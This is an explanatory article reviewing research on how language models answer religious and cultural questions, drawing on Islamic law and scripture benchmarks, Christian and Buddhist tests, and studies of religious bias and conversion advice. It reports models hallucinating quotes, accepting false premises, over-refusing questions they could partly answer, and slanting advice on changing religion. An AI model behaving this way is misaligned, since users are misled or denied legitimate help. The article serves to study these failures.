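# Why language models get religious and cultural questions wrong, and whether native-speaker feedback can correct it

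## What is religious and cultural knowledge, and how does a language model learn it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge number of documents how to produce text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them about religion, local customs and daily life in particular places. The models make more mistakes on these subjects than their general ability would suggest. One proposed remedy is to train them on the judgments of people who grew up with the relevant language and culture.

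Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, the paper that introduced a dataset of the same name, describe one such mistake. Language models often explain the Chinese word "laowai", a common term for foreigners, as disrespectful. Chinese speakers typically use it as a neutral description. Suppose a newcomer to China hears the word from her neighbours and asks a chatbot about it. She comes away believing that they insulted her. She asked because she did not know, so she is badly placed to notice the error, and the neighbours get no chance to put it right. (The paper worked with models from 2024, GPT-4o among them, and newer ones may do better on this word.)

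### Three kinds of question

Researchers who test models on culture seldom define the word. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the diversity of model outputs, points out that they usually substitute a region, a language, or a topic such as food or etiquette. It treats cultural knowledge as what a model can retrieve about languages, dialects, social norms and geopolitical settings. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) starts from a broader social-science definition, the way of life that distinguishes one group from others, and adds that a way of life changes over time. Religious knowledge overlaps with cultural knowledge. For example, a rule about fasting is both a religious doctrine and a custom that a whole neighborhood follows for a month.

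For judging a model's answers, it helps to sort questions by what would make an answer correct.

Some religious and cultural questions have one settled answer. For example, the Throne Verse is verse 255 of the second chapter of the Qur'an, as anyone with a copy can check.

The correct answer to other questions depends on the asker's tradition or region. Most Sunni schools of Islamic law hold that the afternoon prayer begins when an object's shadow has grown beyond its noon length by the height of the object. The Hanafi school usually requires twice that height. A chatbot that gives the earlier time without naming a school may lead a Hanafi to pray too early by the rule of his own school. Some questions require regional knowledge. The CARE guidelines include one about the basin of water that a waiter brings to customers in a Guangdong restaurant, and general knowledge of China may not be enough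 to answer it. Only 101 of the dataset's 3,490 questions concern an area smaller than a country.

Members of one community also disagree among themselves on some questions. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out the most heated of these, such as whether security concerns about the niqab, the face veil that some Muslim women wear, are exaggerated. They kept milder ones, such as whether Chinese people like stinky tofu. Their example of a good answer is that some do and many do not, with an account of what the dish is and where people eat it. A question that divides people can therefore have an accurate answer if it describes the disagreement without taking a side, though it is harder to decide whose description should count.

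The borders between these groups are not firm. "The Lord is my shepherd" opens Psalm 23 in most English Bibles but Psalm 22 in the Latin Vulgate, which follows the Greek numbering, so even the right answer to where a line appears can depend on who is asking. The sorting still matters in practice, because a short, confident sentence is the best reply to a question with a settled answer but is almost always a mistake for other questions.

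A question of any of these kinds is sensitive if an error can offend someone, mislead someone in their religious practice or misrepresent a group. Sensitivity has little to do with difficulty. For example, the chapter number of a verse is easy to look up, but a preacher who gets it wrong in front of a congregation will still regret the mistake. The CARE guidelines use "sensitive" more narrowly. Annotators flag a question as morally sensitive if it might involve a harmful stereotype (the question about "laowai" is their example), and they separately flag any question whose answer changes with time, such as one about a new pension policy.

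### What counts as culture in a test

CARE contains questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and some about other countries. Its annotators put every question into one of five categories. The table gives an example of each from the guidelines. The last column comes from a check in which Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which questions they could answer immediately and confidently, without looking anything up.

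| Category | What it covers | Example | Known without looking up (Chinese / Arab / Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | Facts about things particular to a culture, with one answer | Where does the rice wine Jiafanjiu come from? (Zhejiang) | 50% / 70% / 17% |
| Opinions | Open-ended questions about such things | What are the main ideas of Confucius? | 53% / 90% / 87% |
| Social norms | Accepted ways of dealing with other people | May one call an elder by his or her first name in China? (Generally not) | 96% / 100% / 87% |
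| Commonsense | Everyday facts that locals take for granted | Should one carry toilet paper when going out in China? (Usually) | 100% / 90% / 93% |
| Literacy | Proverbs, slang and literature | What does the Chinese proverb 不管三七二十一 mean? (Roughly, "no matter what") | 56% / 20% / 23% |

People who grew up in a place almost always know how to behave there and what daily life is like, but they are much less sure about its books and famous names. The Arabic speakers could answer only a fifth of the literacy questions unaided, and the Japanese speakers knew about a sixth of the entities. CARE has no category for religion, but a question about scripture or religious law looks more like one about literacy or entities than one about table manners. A native speaker rating a model's answer to such a question may therefore have to look up the correct answer first.

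The categories are somewhat imprecise. For example, the main ideas of Confucius count as "opinion", although a schoolbook would give much the same answer as the dataset.

CARE also represents only some of the ways researchers have understood culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) sorts existing tests into four groups by how they frame culture. The first group treats culture as knowledge, meaning facts that belong to a nation or region, such as its foods, holidays and practices. The second treats it as preference, or what people lean towards. The third treats it as dynamics, the meanings people work out together in a particular situation through talk and stories. The fourth covers bias and tests for harm, chiefly stereotypes and unfair treatment based on identity.

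Cultural knowledge is different from cultural preference, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. *DiSCo* (2026) measures preference by giving a model an ordinary situation and several plausible responses, each rooted in a different culture. No response is wrong, so the method tracks how often the model picks each culture over many questions. In a balanced test with ten cultures, an even-handed model would pick each one a tenth of the time, and bias is measured as the distance from that. A model could therefore name every festival in the Japanese calendar and still favor American responses when asked to plan a weekend. The paper also found that the cultures models neglect by default are harder to bring out by asking for them, so telling the model where they live helps users from those cultures least, even though they have the most need to do it.

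*Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) raises a more basic objection to all lists of questions and answers. Drawing on sociolinguistics, it argues that culture is something people do, which a collection of facts cannot capture. Much of what a model can read about a culture is commentary in which people describe how "they" or "we" behave, and the paper argues that a model that learns from it learns stereotypes. The objection is strong for social norms. "It is generally considered impolite to call an older person by their first name" is a fair summary, but a person who lives in China adjusts the rule daily, according to who is speaking to whom and how well they know each other. The objection is much weaker for a worshipper who wants the time of a prayer or a student looking for a verse, because they want a fact.

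### How a model comes to know any of this

A model's training falls into two broad stages, and errors can enter at either.

Pretraining is the first and by far the larger stage. The program receives a stretch of text, predicts the next word or piece of a word, compares the prediction with what the document contains, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the right continuation more probable. It repeats this over a huge body of documents. The model learns that the Throne Verse is in the second chapter because many documents mention the two together, not because anyone entered the fact, and it keeps no record of where the fact came from. A model is therefore most reliable on subjects people have written about often. If most of the documents that explain "laowai" in English were complaints by foreigners, for example, a model would learn the complaint along with the word. The language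 of the question also matters. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* cites earlier studies in which models gave culturally different answers to the same question in different languages.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and it is a poor assistant. Post-training, which covers all the later stages, turns it into one.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example questions with example answers and train it to reproduce the answers. One CARE item well suited to this pairs a question about "laowai" with an answer in which a Chinese speaker explains that the word is not insulting.

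Preference tuning uses comparisons instead. People rate several answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the higher-rated ones. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of one question with a better and a worse answer. In CARE, native speakers scored answers from nine models on a scale of 1 to 10, and the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each question formed the pair. The paper's experiments mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from such pairs.

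Either method can use native-speaker feedback, meaning questions, answers or ratings from people who grew up with the language and culture concerned. An example answer may contain a fact that was missing from the model's earlier training data. A preference pair only ranks two existing answers, so if both put a verse in the wrong chapter, the model learns to favour the better-worded answer without learning the correct chapter.

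Neither stage gives a model a dependable signal that it lacks knowledge. It can produce a fluent sentence about an obscure ruling as easily as about a famous one. A false sentence that the model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. The website Brewminate describes a chatbot that quoted the medieval Jewish scholar Maimonides to a user named Fixler, who said, "As best I can tell, it made up that quote." This is a single anecdote, and Fixler was not certain, but it shows why invention is particularly damaging in religion. Believers give weight to a saying because of who said it, so a false attribution lends a scholar's authority to words he never wrote.

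A model can instead abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks sufficient grounds. This is the right response to a question about a verse whose source it cannot identify. But a model that declined every question about religion would be useless, even though it would never be wrong. On a question that divides a community, explaining who holds which view may also be more helpful than declining.

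Researchers measure how often models make these mistakes with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Multiple-choice answers can be scored with an answer key, but free-text answers have to be read. Because human readers are slow and expensive, many researchers use a model judge, a second language model that grades the first. The CARE experiments used GPT-4o, which received the question, a reference answer and the answer under test, then wrote a short critique and gave a score from 1 to 10. Its scores tracked those of native speakers closely (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect), although it gave ones and tens more often than they did. This method depends on the reference answer. If the reference answer to a question about prayer times gives only the Hanafi rule, the judge could well mark the other schools' answer as an error.

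### How many people ask

The best public figures on religious use come from OpenAI, which analysed requests to ChatGPT between September 2025 and September 2026. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly, most about Islam* (2026) reported in October that the chatbot receives about 70 million requests about religion each week. Islam accounts for 45% of them, Christianity for 34%, Hinduism for 4%, Judaism for 2% and Buddhism for 1%. Requests about Islam rise around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and those about Christianity rise around Easter.

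About 22 million requests a week concern the study of religious texts, and nearly half of all messages about Christianity are about passages in the Bible. Another 16 million requests concern practices and holidays, where the right answer often depends on the tradition, and a similar number concern belief, meaning and spiritual guidance. If models got one in a hundred of the requests about texts wrong, they would give about 220,000 faulty answers every week. OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth". That is a sensible aim, but a chatbot acts as an arbiter when it presents one school's rule as the rule of Islam, even if its makers didn't intend it to.

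Religion makes up a small share of what people ask ChatGPT. Users were sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of research on the chatbot, so 70 million a week is about four messages in a thousand. The figures also don't show the askers' own faith. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* suggests that some askers may be learning about a religion other than their own.

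The five named religions add up to 86%, which leaves roughly 10 million requests a week. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asked on behalf of modern Pagans how OpenAI recognises a request about a minority faith. OpenAI may have used a language model, as it did for a separate data release from the same month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, explains that a model sorted the requests in that release into topics and no person read them. If OpenAI counted religious requests in the same way, the figures for small religions depend on how well a model recognises their vocabulary and festivals.

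## How accurate are answers about religious law and scripture?

Most direct tests of accuracy on religious questions concern Islam, and the results depend heavily on the kind of question. The best recent models identify verses of the Qur'an almost perfectly. The best of nine models got about two thirds of the marks in a test on classical Islamic law books. Older models gave fully correct answers fewer than half the time when asked to state the ruling of a particular school in their own words.

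### One question in four schools

Sunni Islam has four major schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Sunnis generally accept all four as valid. The schools often agree, but they differ, for example, on whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, such as a relative who died abroad.

All four schools start from the Prophet Muhammad's prayer for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died far away. The Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that this was a privilege of the Prophet alone, so the prayer is not prescribed for anyone else. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that it is prescribed, based on two authentic hadiths (reports of what the Prophet said or did). They reply that anyone who claims a special privilege has to prove it.

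Suppose four men, one from each Sunni school of law, ask a chatbot whether to say the funeral prayer for an uncle buried overseas. It answers yes to all four, citing a hadith in which the Prophet did the same. That ruling is right for the Shafi'i and the Hanbali, but the Hanafi and Maliki schools reject it. If the Hanafi and the Maliki look up the hadith, they will find that it exists and trust the chatbot more. A confident no would be wrong for the Shafi'i and the Hanbali, and saying only that scholars differ wouldn't tell any of the men what to do. A useful reply would say which schools hold which view, or ask the man which school he follows.

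### Rulings in the models' own words

The funeral question comes from FiqhQA, a benchmark named after *fiqh*, the Arabic word for Islamic jurisprudence. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) extracted rulings from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law, mostly on worship, with some on marriage and divorce. GPT-4o turned the rulings into questions and answers, which native Arabic speakers then checked. The benchmark has 120 questions, each in Arabic and English with a reference answer for every school, which makes 960 question-answer pairs.

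Six models answered in free text. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and rated it fully correct, partly correct or wrong. The table gives averages over the four schools. Fanar and Allam were built for Arabic and English.

| Model | English: fully correct / partly / wrong | Arabic: fully correct / partly / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% / 38% / 17% | 28% / 53% / 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% / 44% / 16% | 26% / 51% / 23% |
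| Fanar | 37% / 38% / 26% | 28% / 48% / 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% / 39% / 38% | 6% / 36% / 58% |
| Allam | 24% / 36% / 40% | 9% / 45% / 46% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15% / 46% / 39% | 7% / 47% / 47% |

Every model gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic than in English, even though the encyclopedia is in Arabic and the English questions are translations. But GPT-4o's share of wrong answers barely rose. Its drop in fully correct answers was mostly matched by a rise in "partly correct" ones, a grade an answer could get just for adding relevant detail that the question had not asked for. GPT-4o may have been vaguer or wordier in Arabic without being wrong much more often. Gemma 2 clearly got worse, with wrong answers rising from 38% in English to 58% in Arabic.

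The accuracy of GPT-4o's English answers also varied by school. It was fully correct on 56% of Hanafi rulings, 49% of Hanbali, 41% of Shafi'i and 37% of Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. Another possible reason is that the Hanafi reference answers are more accurate, because the research team knew that school best and used that knowledge to correct several entries. In Arabic the gap nearly vanished, with all four schools between 26% and 30%.

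GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, took the test and marked it. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that this makes the evaluation circular. Human checks on a sample of answers reduce this concern. Agreement between GPT-4o's marks and those of human annotators was 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic, where 1 would be perfect. The two people marking the Arabic answers agreed with each other only at 0.69. The objection casts more doubt on GPT-4o's first place than on the overall finding of low accuracy, since any favoritism would have raised its score and it still gave a fully correct answer less than half the time.

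Atif and colleagues also tested whether the three best models would decline to answer when unsure. On a tenth of the questions, they told the models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the questions and got nearly all of the others right. In English, it declined only 20% and got 40% wrong. GPT-4o never declined in English and got about 45% wrong. Given a sterner warning, Fanar declined 84% of the questions in Arabic but just 4% in English, where 54% of its answers were wrong.

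According to the paper, Gemini and Fanar were better at abstaining than the other models, but this is mainly true in Arabic, and the sample had only 48 questions per language, counting each school separately. Gemini was also too cautious. Without the warning, 77% of its Arabic answers on the full test were at least partly correct, so it must have withheld many that were at least partly useful.

### Verses, sayings and rulings in multiple choice

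*IslamicMMLU* has more recent scores. Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic between December 2025 and March 2026. The Qur'an questions ask how many verses a chapter has, which chapter a verse comes from, or what a verse with a given number says. The wrong options include the most similar verse elsewhere in the book and a verse two places away, which makes them hard to dismiss. The hadith questions draw on the six collections that Sunnis treat as canonical. The law questions come from an encyclopedia of the four schools, and a professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo approved 207 of the 213 that he checked.

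| Model | Qur'an | Hadith | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.3% | 93.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.6% | 90.8% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 82.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.4% | 41.6% | 45.2% |

Guessing would give a score of 25%. GPT-5 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o on the Qur'an but only 5 points higher on law. The best models answer almost all the scripture questions correctly, while even Gemini 3 Flash missed about one law question in nine.

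GPT-4o scored 78.5% on the multiple-choice law questions but gave fully correct answers to 28% of FiqhQA's questions, even though both tests were in Arabic and covered the same four schools. The topics differ somewhat, but the format probably matters more, because recognizing a ruling among four options is much easier than stating it without options. If partly correct answers count, GPT-4o's FiqhQA score in Arabic is 81%, close to its multiple-choice score. FiqhQA is closer to real use, because people who consult a chatbot don't supply four options, but its results come from much older models.

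Some of the hadith questions ask whether a report is authentic, good, weak or fabricated. The grade matters because jurists derive rulings from the reports they consider reliable. Gemini 3 Flash got 82.9% of these questions right, its lowest score on any of the four hadith tasks. That score may overstate its ability, because the "fabricated" items were lines from Arabic poems, which a model could recognize by their style, whereas a forger would write something that sounded like a hadith.

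Another 800 questions name no school, and each option is the correct ruling of one school. They test which school a model follows when the user doesn't specify one, as many users won't. Gemini 3 Flash spread its choices almost evenly, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained significant after statistical correction. This is odd because GPT-5.1's 35.6% of 800 answers is far more than chance would produce. It is therefore best not to rely heavily on these figures.

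### Classical law books

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. An expert in Islamic law read 38 law books written over about 1,200 years and drew questions from them. The books belong to seven schools, and seven of the 38 are Shia works. The benchmark has 718 questions in 13 tasks, which the expert ranked as low, moderate or high in complexity. Nine models answered in English without looking anything up, and OpenAI's o3 compared their answers with the reference answers.

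GPT-5 had the highest share of correct answers, 67.65%, and a hallucination rate of 21.25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close behind at 65.63% correct and hallucinated slightly less (19.18%). Two models scored below 35%, GPT-OSS-120B at 32.72% and the very small Llama 3.1 8B at 30.96%, and both hallucinated in more than 55% of their answers. In this paper, a hallucination is any answer that is wholly incorrect, or one that is partly correct but contains an invention.

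The overall scores are averages of the 13 tasks, so a task with 5 questions counts as much as one with 267. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 77%. That figure isn't much better as a summary, because the 267-question task is about whether a given book discusses a given concept, and a model could apparently do well on it by answering yes nearly every time. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% on it. GPT-5's results by task are more informative than either average.

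| Task | Experts' ranking | Questions | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the school, author or century of a book | Low | 146 | 82–92% |
| Say whether a book discusses a concept | Low | 267 | 94% |
| Say whether the author cites another jurist, and whom | Low | 83 | 47% |
| Recall a legal maxim or article | Low | 13 | 62% |
| List the conditions of a valid contract | Moderate | 34 | 47% |
| Distinguish two similar rules | Moderate | 21 | 57% |
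| Summarize what a legal code provides | Moderate | 57 | 58% |
| Explain the reason behind a ruling | High | 63 | 78% |
| Apply a rule to a new case | High | 12 | 50% |
| Compare positions across schools | High | 5 | 60% |
| Connect a ruling to a general maxim | High | 17 | 71% |

GPT-5 averaged 54% on the moderate tasks and 65% on the supposedly harder ones. When every question counts equally, the gap widens to 54% against 72%. Elmahjub and colleagues call this a "Mid-Complexity Failure Zone". They illustrate it with two answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one eleventh-century Hanafi manual. Claude correctly explained why Hanafi law forbids selling one debt for another. But when asked for the conditions of a *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods delivered later, it gave a list that did not match the six conditions in the reference answer.

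The paper attributes the errors to too little classical Islamic law in the models' training data. The models can produce long answers about familiar principles such as the ban on usury, but an exact list has to come from a particular text, and a model that hasn't learned that text fills in plausible items. The paper adds that language models are inherently better at producing coherent text than at retrieving exact facts.

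The claim about exact recall is well supported, but "mid-complexity" is a misleading name for it. GPT-5 did as badly at naming the jurists an author cites, which is a "low" task, as it did at listing conditions. In all these tasks, the answer is in one particular book. The better results on the "high" tasks also come largely from explaining reasons, which makes up 63 of their 97 questions. Results for applying a rule to a new case were no better than those for the moderate tasks, though 12 questions are too few to prove much.

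The evidence gives less support to the suggestion that language models are poorly suited to exact recall. GPT-5 scored 98% on the Qur'an questions in *IslamicMMLU*, many of which require telling apart nearly identical verses. Multiple choice makes that easier, but a model that couldn't recall exact text would not get close to 98%. Models probably recall the Qur'an better than the details of an old law manual because far more web pages repeat it. Access to the text also seems to matter. Fanar got 56.9% of the Qur'an questions right, while Fanar-Sadiq, a version that looks up Islamic sources before it answers, got 94.4%.

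Missing texts are therefore a plausible cause, but Elmahjub and colleagues go too far in concluding that Islamic legal content is largely absent from training data. They favored books that are less common on the web to stop models from reciting memorized text, so low scores on those books don't show how well a model knows popular ones. Their other main evidence is that adding a few worked examples to the prompt hardly helped. But examples mostly teach the format of an answer, so they would fail to help whether a text was missing from the training data or appeared too rarely for the model to memorize it. Settling the question would require examining the training data.

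Some of the errors may also come from the reference answers. In the *salam* example, Claude said that the goods must be available and that the contract must name the place of delivery, and o3 marked both conditions as invented. Hanafi jurists have traditionally discussed both as requirements, the second at least for goods that are expensive to transport, so Claude may have departed from the reference list without making anything up. This problem affects tasks that ask for lists more than tasks that ask for reasons, since an explanation can earn full marks in many wordings. Two human experts who graded 140 answers agreed fairly well with each other and with o3, but they used the same reference answers.

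The models also sometimes accept false premises, and this weakness is less open to dispute. Fifty-one of the questions contain a false statement. One asks how a "major Maliki work" organizes the law, although the book is Hanafi. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 4 of the 51 false statements, GPT-5 accepted 9 and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. The models rarely answered that they didn't know. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so most often, at under 4% of the time, and several of the others almost never did. The models, particularly the weaker ones, may therefore confirm a user's mistaken belief.

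### Christianity, Judaism and other faiths

No test of another religion measures accuracy in this much detail. The closest for Christianity is *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026), which tested 14 models on 120 scenarios. The scenarios cover core beliefs such as the Trinity, matters that divide churches such as infant baptism, lesser questions such as the details of the end times, and requests for pastoral help. A panel of three models graded the answers out of 100.

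Without special instructions, the models averaged 87. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each got 92, and Llama 4 Maverick got 74. The lowest average among the five components of the grade was 84, for the component that covers invented citations, distorted Scripture and unsupported claims.

The models scored higher on disputes between churches (89) than on core beliefs (85), even though Christians have written most about core beliefs. The grading rules probably explain this. The test is Protestant in design, and answers lose marks for presenting a core belief as one interpretation among several, even if they correctly state, for example, what the creed says about the Trinity.

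Chao also told the models to present the differing views of faithful Christians, much like the obvious fix for the funeral question. This raised scores on matters that divide churches from 89 to 91. But a chatbot that tries to report every tradition has more chances to misquote one, and false claims about sources became the most common fault, with 54 cases in 2,198 answers.

These grades need more caution than the Islamic scores. To check them, Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers from different churches. The panel's grades differed from the original grades by 9.5 points on average and were more lenient in 92% of comparisons. Simulated theologians are a weak substitute for real ones, and a quality score of 87 out of 100 does not mean that 87% of the answers were accurate.

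Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) wrote the 555 dilemmas in *FaithfulBench*, which cover seven religious traditions and a secular control. They used them to test whether newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, give advice that upholds the user's faith. In one dilemma, a Catholic must decide whether to consent to an assisted death for a dying father. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered that the Church cannot approve it, described palliative care as the faithful alternative and got the top score. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside, it answered that the father's own choice would carry "very great weight" and got the lowest score. Its first answer had stated the doctrine correctly, so the low score doesn't reflect a mistake about Catholic teaching. *FaithfulBench* measures how well models hold to a teaching under pressure, but doesn't establish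 how often they get the teaching wrong.

In the work on the Protestant dilemmas, however, Kadous and colleagues compared the practical advice in the authoritative texts of seven Protestant traditions on the same everyday pastoral questions. The advice was identical on 78% of them. A single answer would therefore serve most Protestants most of the time, but on about a fifth of the questions it would have the same problem as the funeral prayer.

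*PaliBench* (2026) compared ten models' English translations of Buddhist scripture with three published translations by scholars. The 1,700 passages were in Pali, the language of the oldest complete Buddhist canon. For the best models, more than 93% of passages were at least as close to the scholars' versions as those versions were to one another. The share of outliers ranged from 3% to 40% across models. This is encouraging for readers who already have a passage to translate, but the test supplied the text, so it doesn't show whether a model can identify where a teaching comes from.

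Evidence on Judaism is thinner. The blog post *LLM Semicha, Part I* describes an informal trial of three older models, two of which could search the web, on an Israeli exam for rabbis. *Selective Reception* (2026) covers a more specialized subject, how later Jewish writers interpreted the mystical hints in the Bible commentary of Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century rabbi. Two scholars independently judged the claims a model extracted from those writings and agreed only weakly on which were correct, so an accuracy score on such material would mean little for any model.

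Comparable tests of Hindu or Sikh scripture are hard to find. *FaithfulBench* includes neither religion, although ChatGPT gets nearly three million requests about Hinduism every week. The nearest work on Sikhism, *Live Gurbani Tracking* (2026), describes software that captions hymns as people sing them. Sikhs revere their scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as a living Guru and consider a misspelling on the screen disrespectful. The software therefore shows nothing when its confidence is low, which is a stricter standard than any of the question-and-answer tests use. ICJS, an interfaith institute in Baltimore, plans a benchmark that will score chatbots on accuracy, tone and bias.

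The Islamic results don't show how accurate models are on Hindu, Jewish or Sikh questions, or even whether they do better or worse on them. The Qur'an, with 6,236 numbered verses in one language, is unusually easy to test models on, and probably for them to learn. Results could be quite different for a tradition with several versions of its scripture, or with less of it online. FiqhQA and *IslamicMMLU* also leave out Shia law, so the results don't cover all of Islam.

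The accuracy scores also only cover models up to around the beginning of 2026. Newer models may well do better, but not necessarily on law. In *IslamicMMLU*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.7% on the law questions, below the 81.1% of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though it did much better on the Qur'an.

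## Do models treat religions evenly, and do they leave religion out?

A chatbot can state every doctrine correctly and still encourage people to join one religion while discouraging them from joining another. It can also give long advice on grief without mentioning prayer or clergy. Researchers found both behaviors in leading models in 2026, although people disagree about whether leaving religion out is a fault.

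*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) found that 66% of the passages OpenAI's GPT-3, an older model, wrote from a prompt about Muslims involved violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religious groups. OpenAI then fine-tuned a version to remove such output. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (Hemmatian and Varshney, 2022) found little of the bias in that version, but much of the violence returned when the prompts included common Muslim names. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous and colleagues, 2024) found that in Arabic text, models favored Western names, foods and drinks even where the sentence called for Arab ones.

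### Survey answers in Asia

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' output with public opinion in 12 Asian countries and territories, using three Pew Research Center surveys. The models were GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3, all of which are small or well behind current models.

The researchers give the model a multiple-choice survey question and, instead of letting it write an answer, record the probability it assigns to each option, say 70% to A, 20% to B, 8% to C and 2% to D. Then they work out how the public answered, weighting the respondents to reflect the national population. Suppose 50% chose A, 30% B, 15% C and 5% D. The researchers measure how far apart the two sets of percentages are and average the result over all the questions.

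Their headline measure, "representativeness", depends on how much probability would have to move along the row of options, and how far, to turn the model's percentages into the public's. For a question with N options, the score is 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the sum of each amount moved times the number of steps it moves. In the example, 20 points move from A to B, 10 from B to C and 3 from C to D, so W is 0.33 and the score is 1 − 0.33/3, or 0.89. A model that gave every option 25% would still score 0.75, so 0.89 is less impressive than it sounds.

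| Questions about | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| Age, gender, income and the like | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Other subjects | 92.8% | 89.5% |

Shankar and colleagues conclude that models represent the public worst on religion, but their figures only partly support this. Compared with religious questions, GPT-4o-Mini did worse on demographic ones and Gemini did slightly worse on miscellaneous ones. The paper reports a gap of about five points between religious and non-religious questions, but its "non-religious" scores are identical to those for politics, the best group for both models. On the other two distance measures, which the paper treats as its main ones, whether a question was about religion made almost no difference, and Gemini matched the public slightly better on religious questions.

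The sorting of questions was rough, too. A question counted as religious if it contained the word "religion" or "religious". The surveys are largely about religion, so a question on prayer or the afterlife could easily have landed on the other side. All this leaves a modest gap on religion, measured one way, in older models. (Whether a model ought to mirror public opinion at all is a separate matter.)

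Telling a model "You are a citizen of [country]" moved its answers on religion closer to that country's public's but didn't close the gap. Asking in the local language also helped somewhat. On one distance measure, where 0 means identical answers and 1 means completely different ones, Gemma 3 improved from 0.47 to 0.32 in Sri Lanka when the questions were in Sinhala instead of English. Mistral improved from 0.53 to 0.48 in Korea, and Llama from 0.88 to 0.81 in Taiwan. But on another measure Gemma improved only from 0.49 to 0.47, and the other two didn't improve at all. By the first measure, Llama's answers were very unlike the Taiwanese public's in either language, yet the paper also gives it a representativeness score of 0.95 there. The measures disagree so much that it would be unwise to base a strong claim on any one of them.

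The evidence about minority groups comes from a different test, which presents flattering and unflattering scenarios about Indian religious groups, asks the model which is more plausible, and turns its choices into ratings like those of chess players. For GPT-4o-Mini, the unflattering scenarios rated higher for Shia Muslims (by 28.9 points), Sunni Muslims (23.3), Jains (16.8) and Parsis (16.5). The flattering ones rated higher for Hindus (13.0), but also for two minorities, Sikhs (9.3) and Christians (5.0), so the model did not simply favor the majority. The leanings are also mild. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, the largest of these gaps means the model would pick the unflattering scenario about 54% of the time.

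Shankar and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-Mini to choose the more "socially acceptable" of two sentences, one of which contained a religious stereotype. It avoided the stereotype about 92% of the time. Training can apparently teach a model which sentence is more acceptable without removing the underlying association, much as in the experiment with Muslim names.

### Advice on changing religion

Questions about conversion test evenness more directly, because the two religions can be swapped. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models this way. A simulated user told each model that they had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The study used 14 categories, including atheism and agnosticism, which make 91 pairs. Asking about each pair in both directions gave 182 questions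 per model and 3,640 answers in all. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people also scored a sample of 28 answers, and GPT-5.4's scores agreed closely with theirs (0.90 out of 1).

Grok 4.20 was the least even-handed model. When a lifelong Catholic felt drawn to Buddhism, it answered "you don't need to abandon Catholicism", recommended prayer and warned against "spiritual tourism". When a lifelong Buddhist felt drawn to Catholicism, it praised the user's bravery and suggested that the pull "may be what Christians call grace". The first answer scored 2 and the second scored 7. Both were written largely from a Catholic perspective. DeepSeek v3.1 went further and wrote as a believer, telling an agnostic interested in the Latter-day Saints that "we believe in continuing revelation". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same question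 by mentioning the social difficulties of leaving that church.

To compare religions, Israelsen and colleagues subtracted the average score for leaving each one from the average score for joining it. A result of zero means even treatment. On this measure, all 20 models favored Catholicism and disfavored the Jehovah's Witnesses. Averaged over the models, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism also scored high, while atheism and agnosticism scored low. Islam, Hinduism, Judaism and Buddhism scored close to zero.

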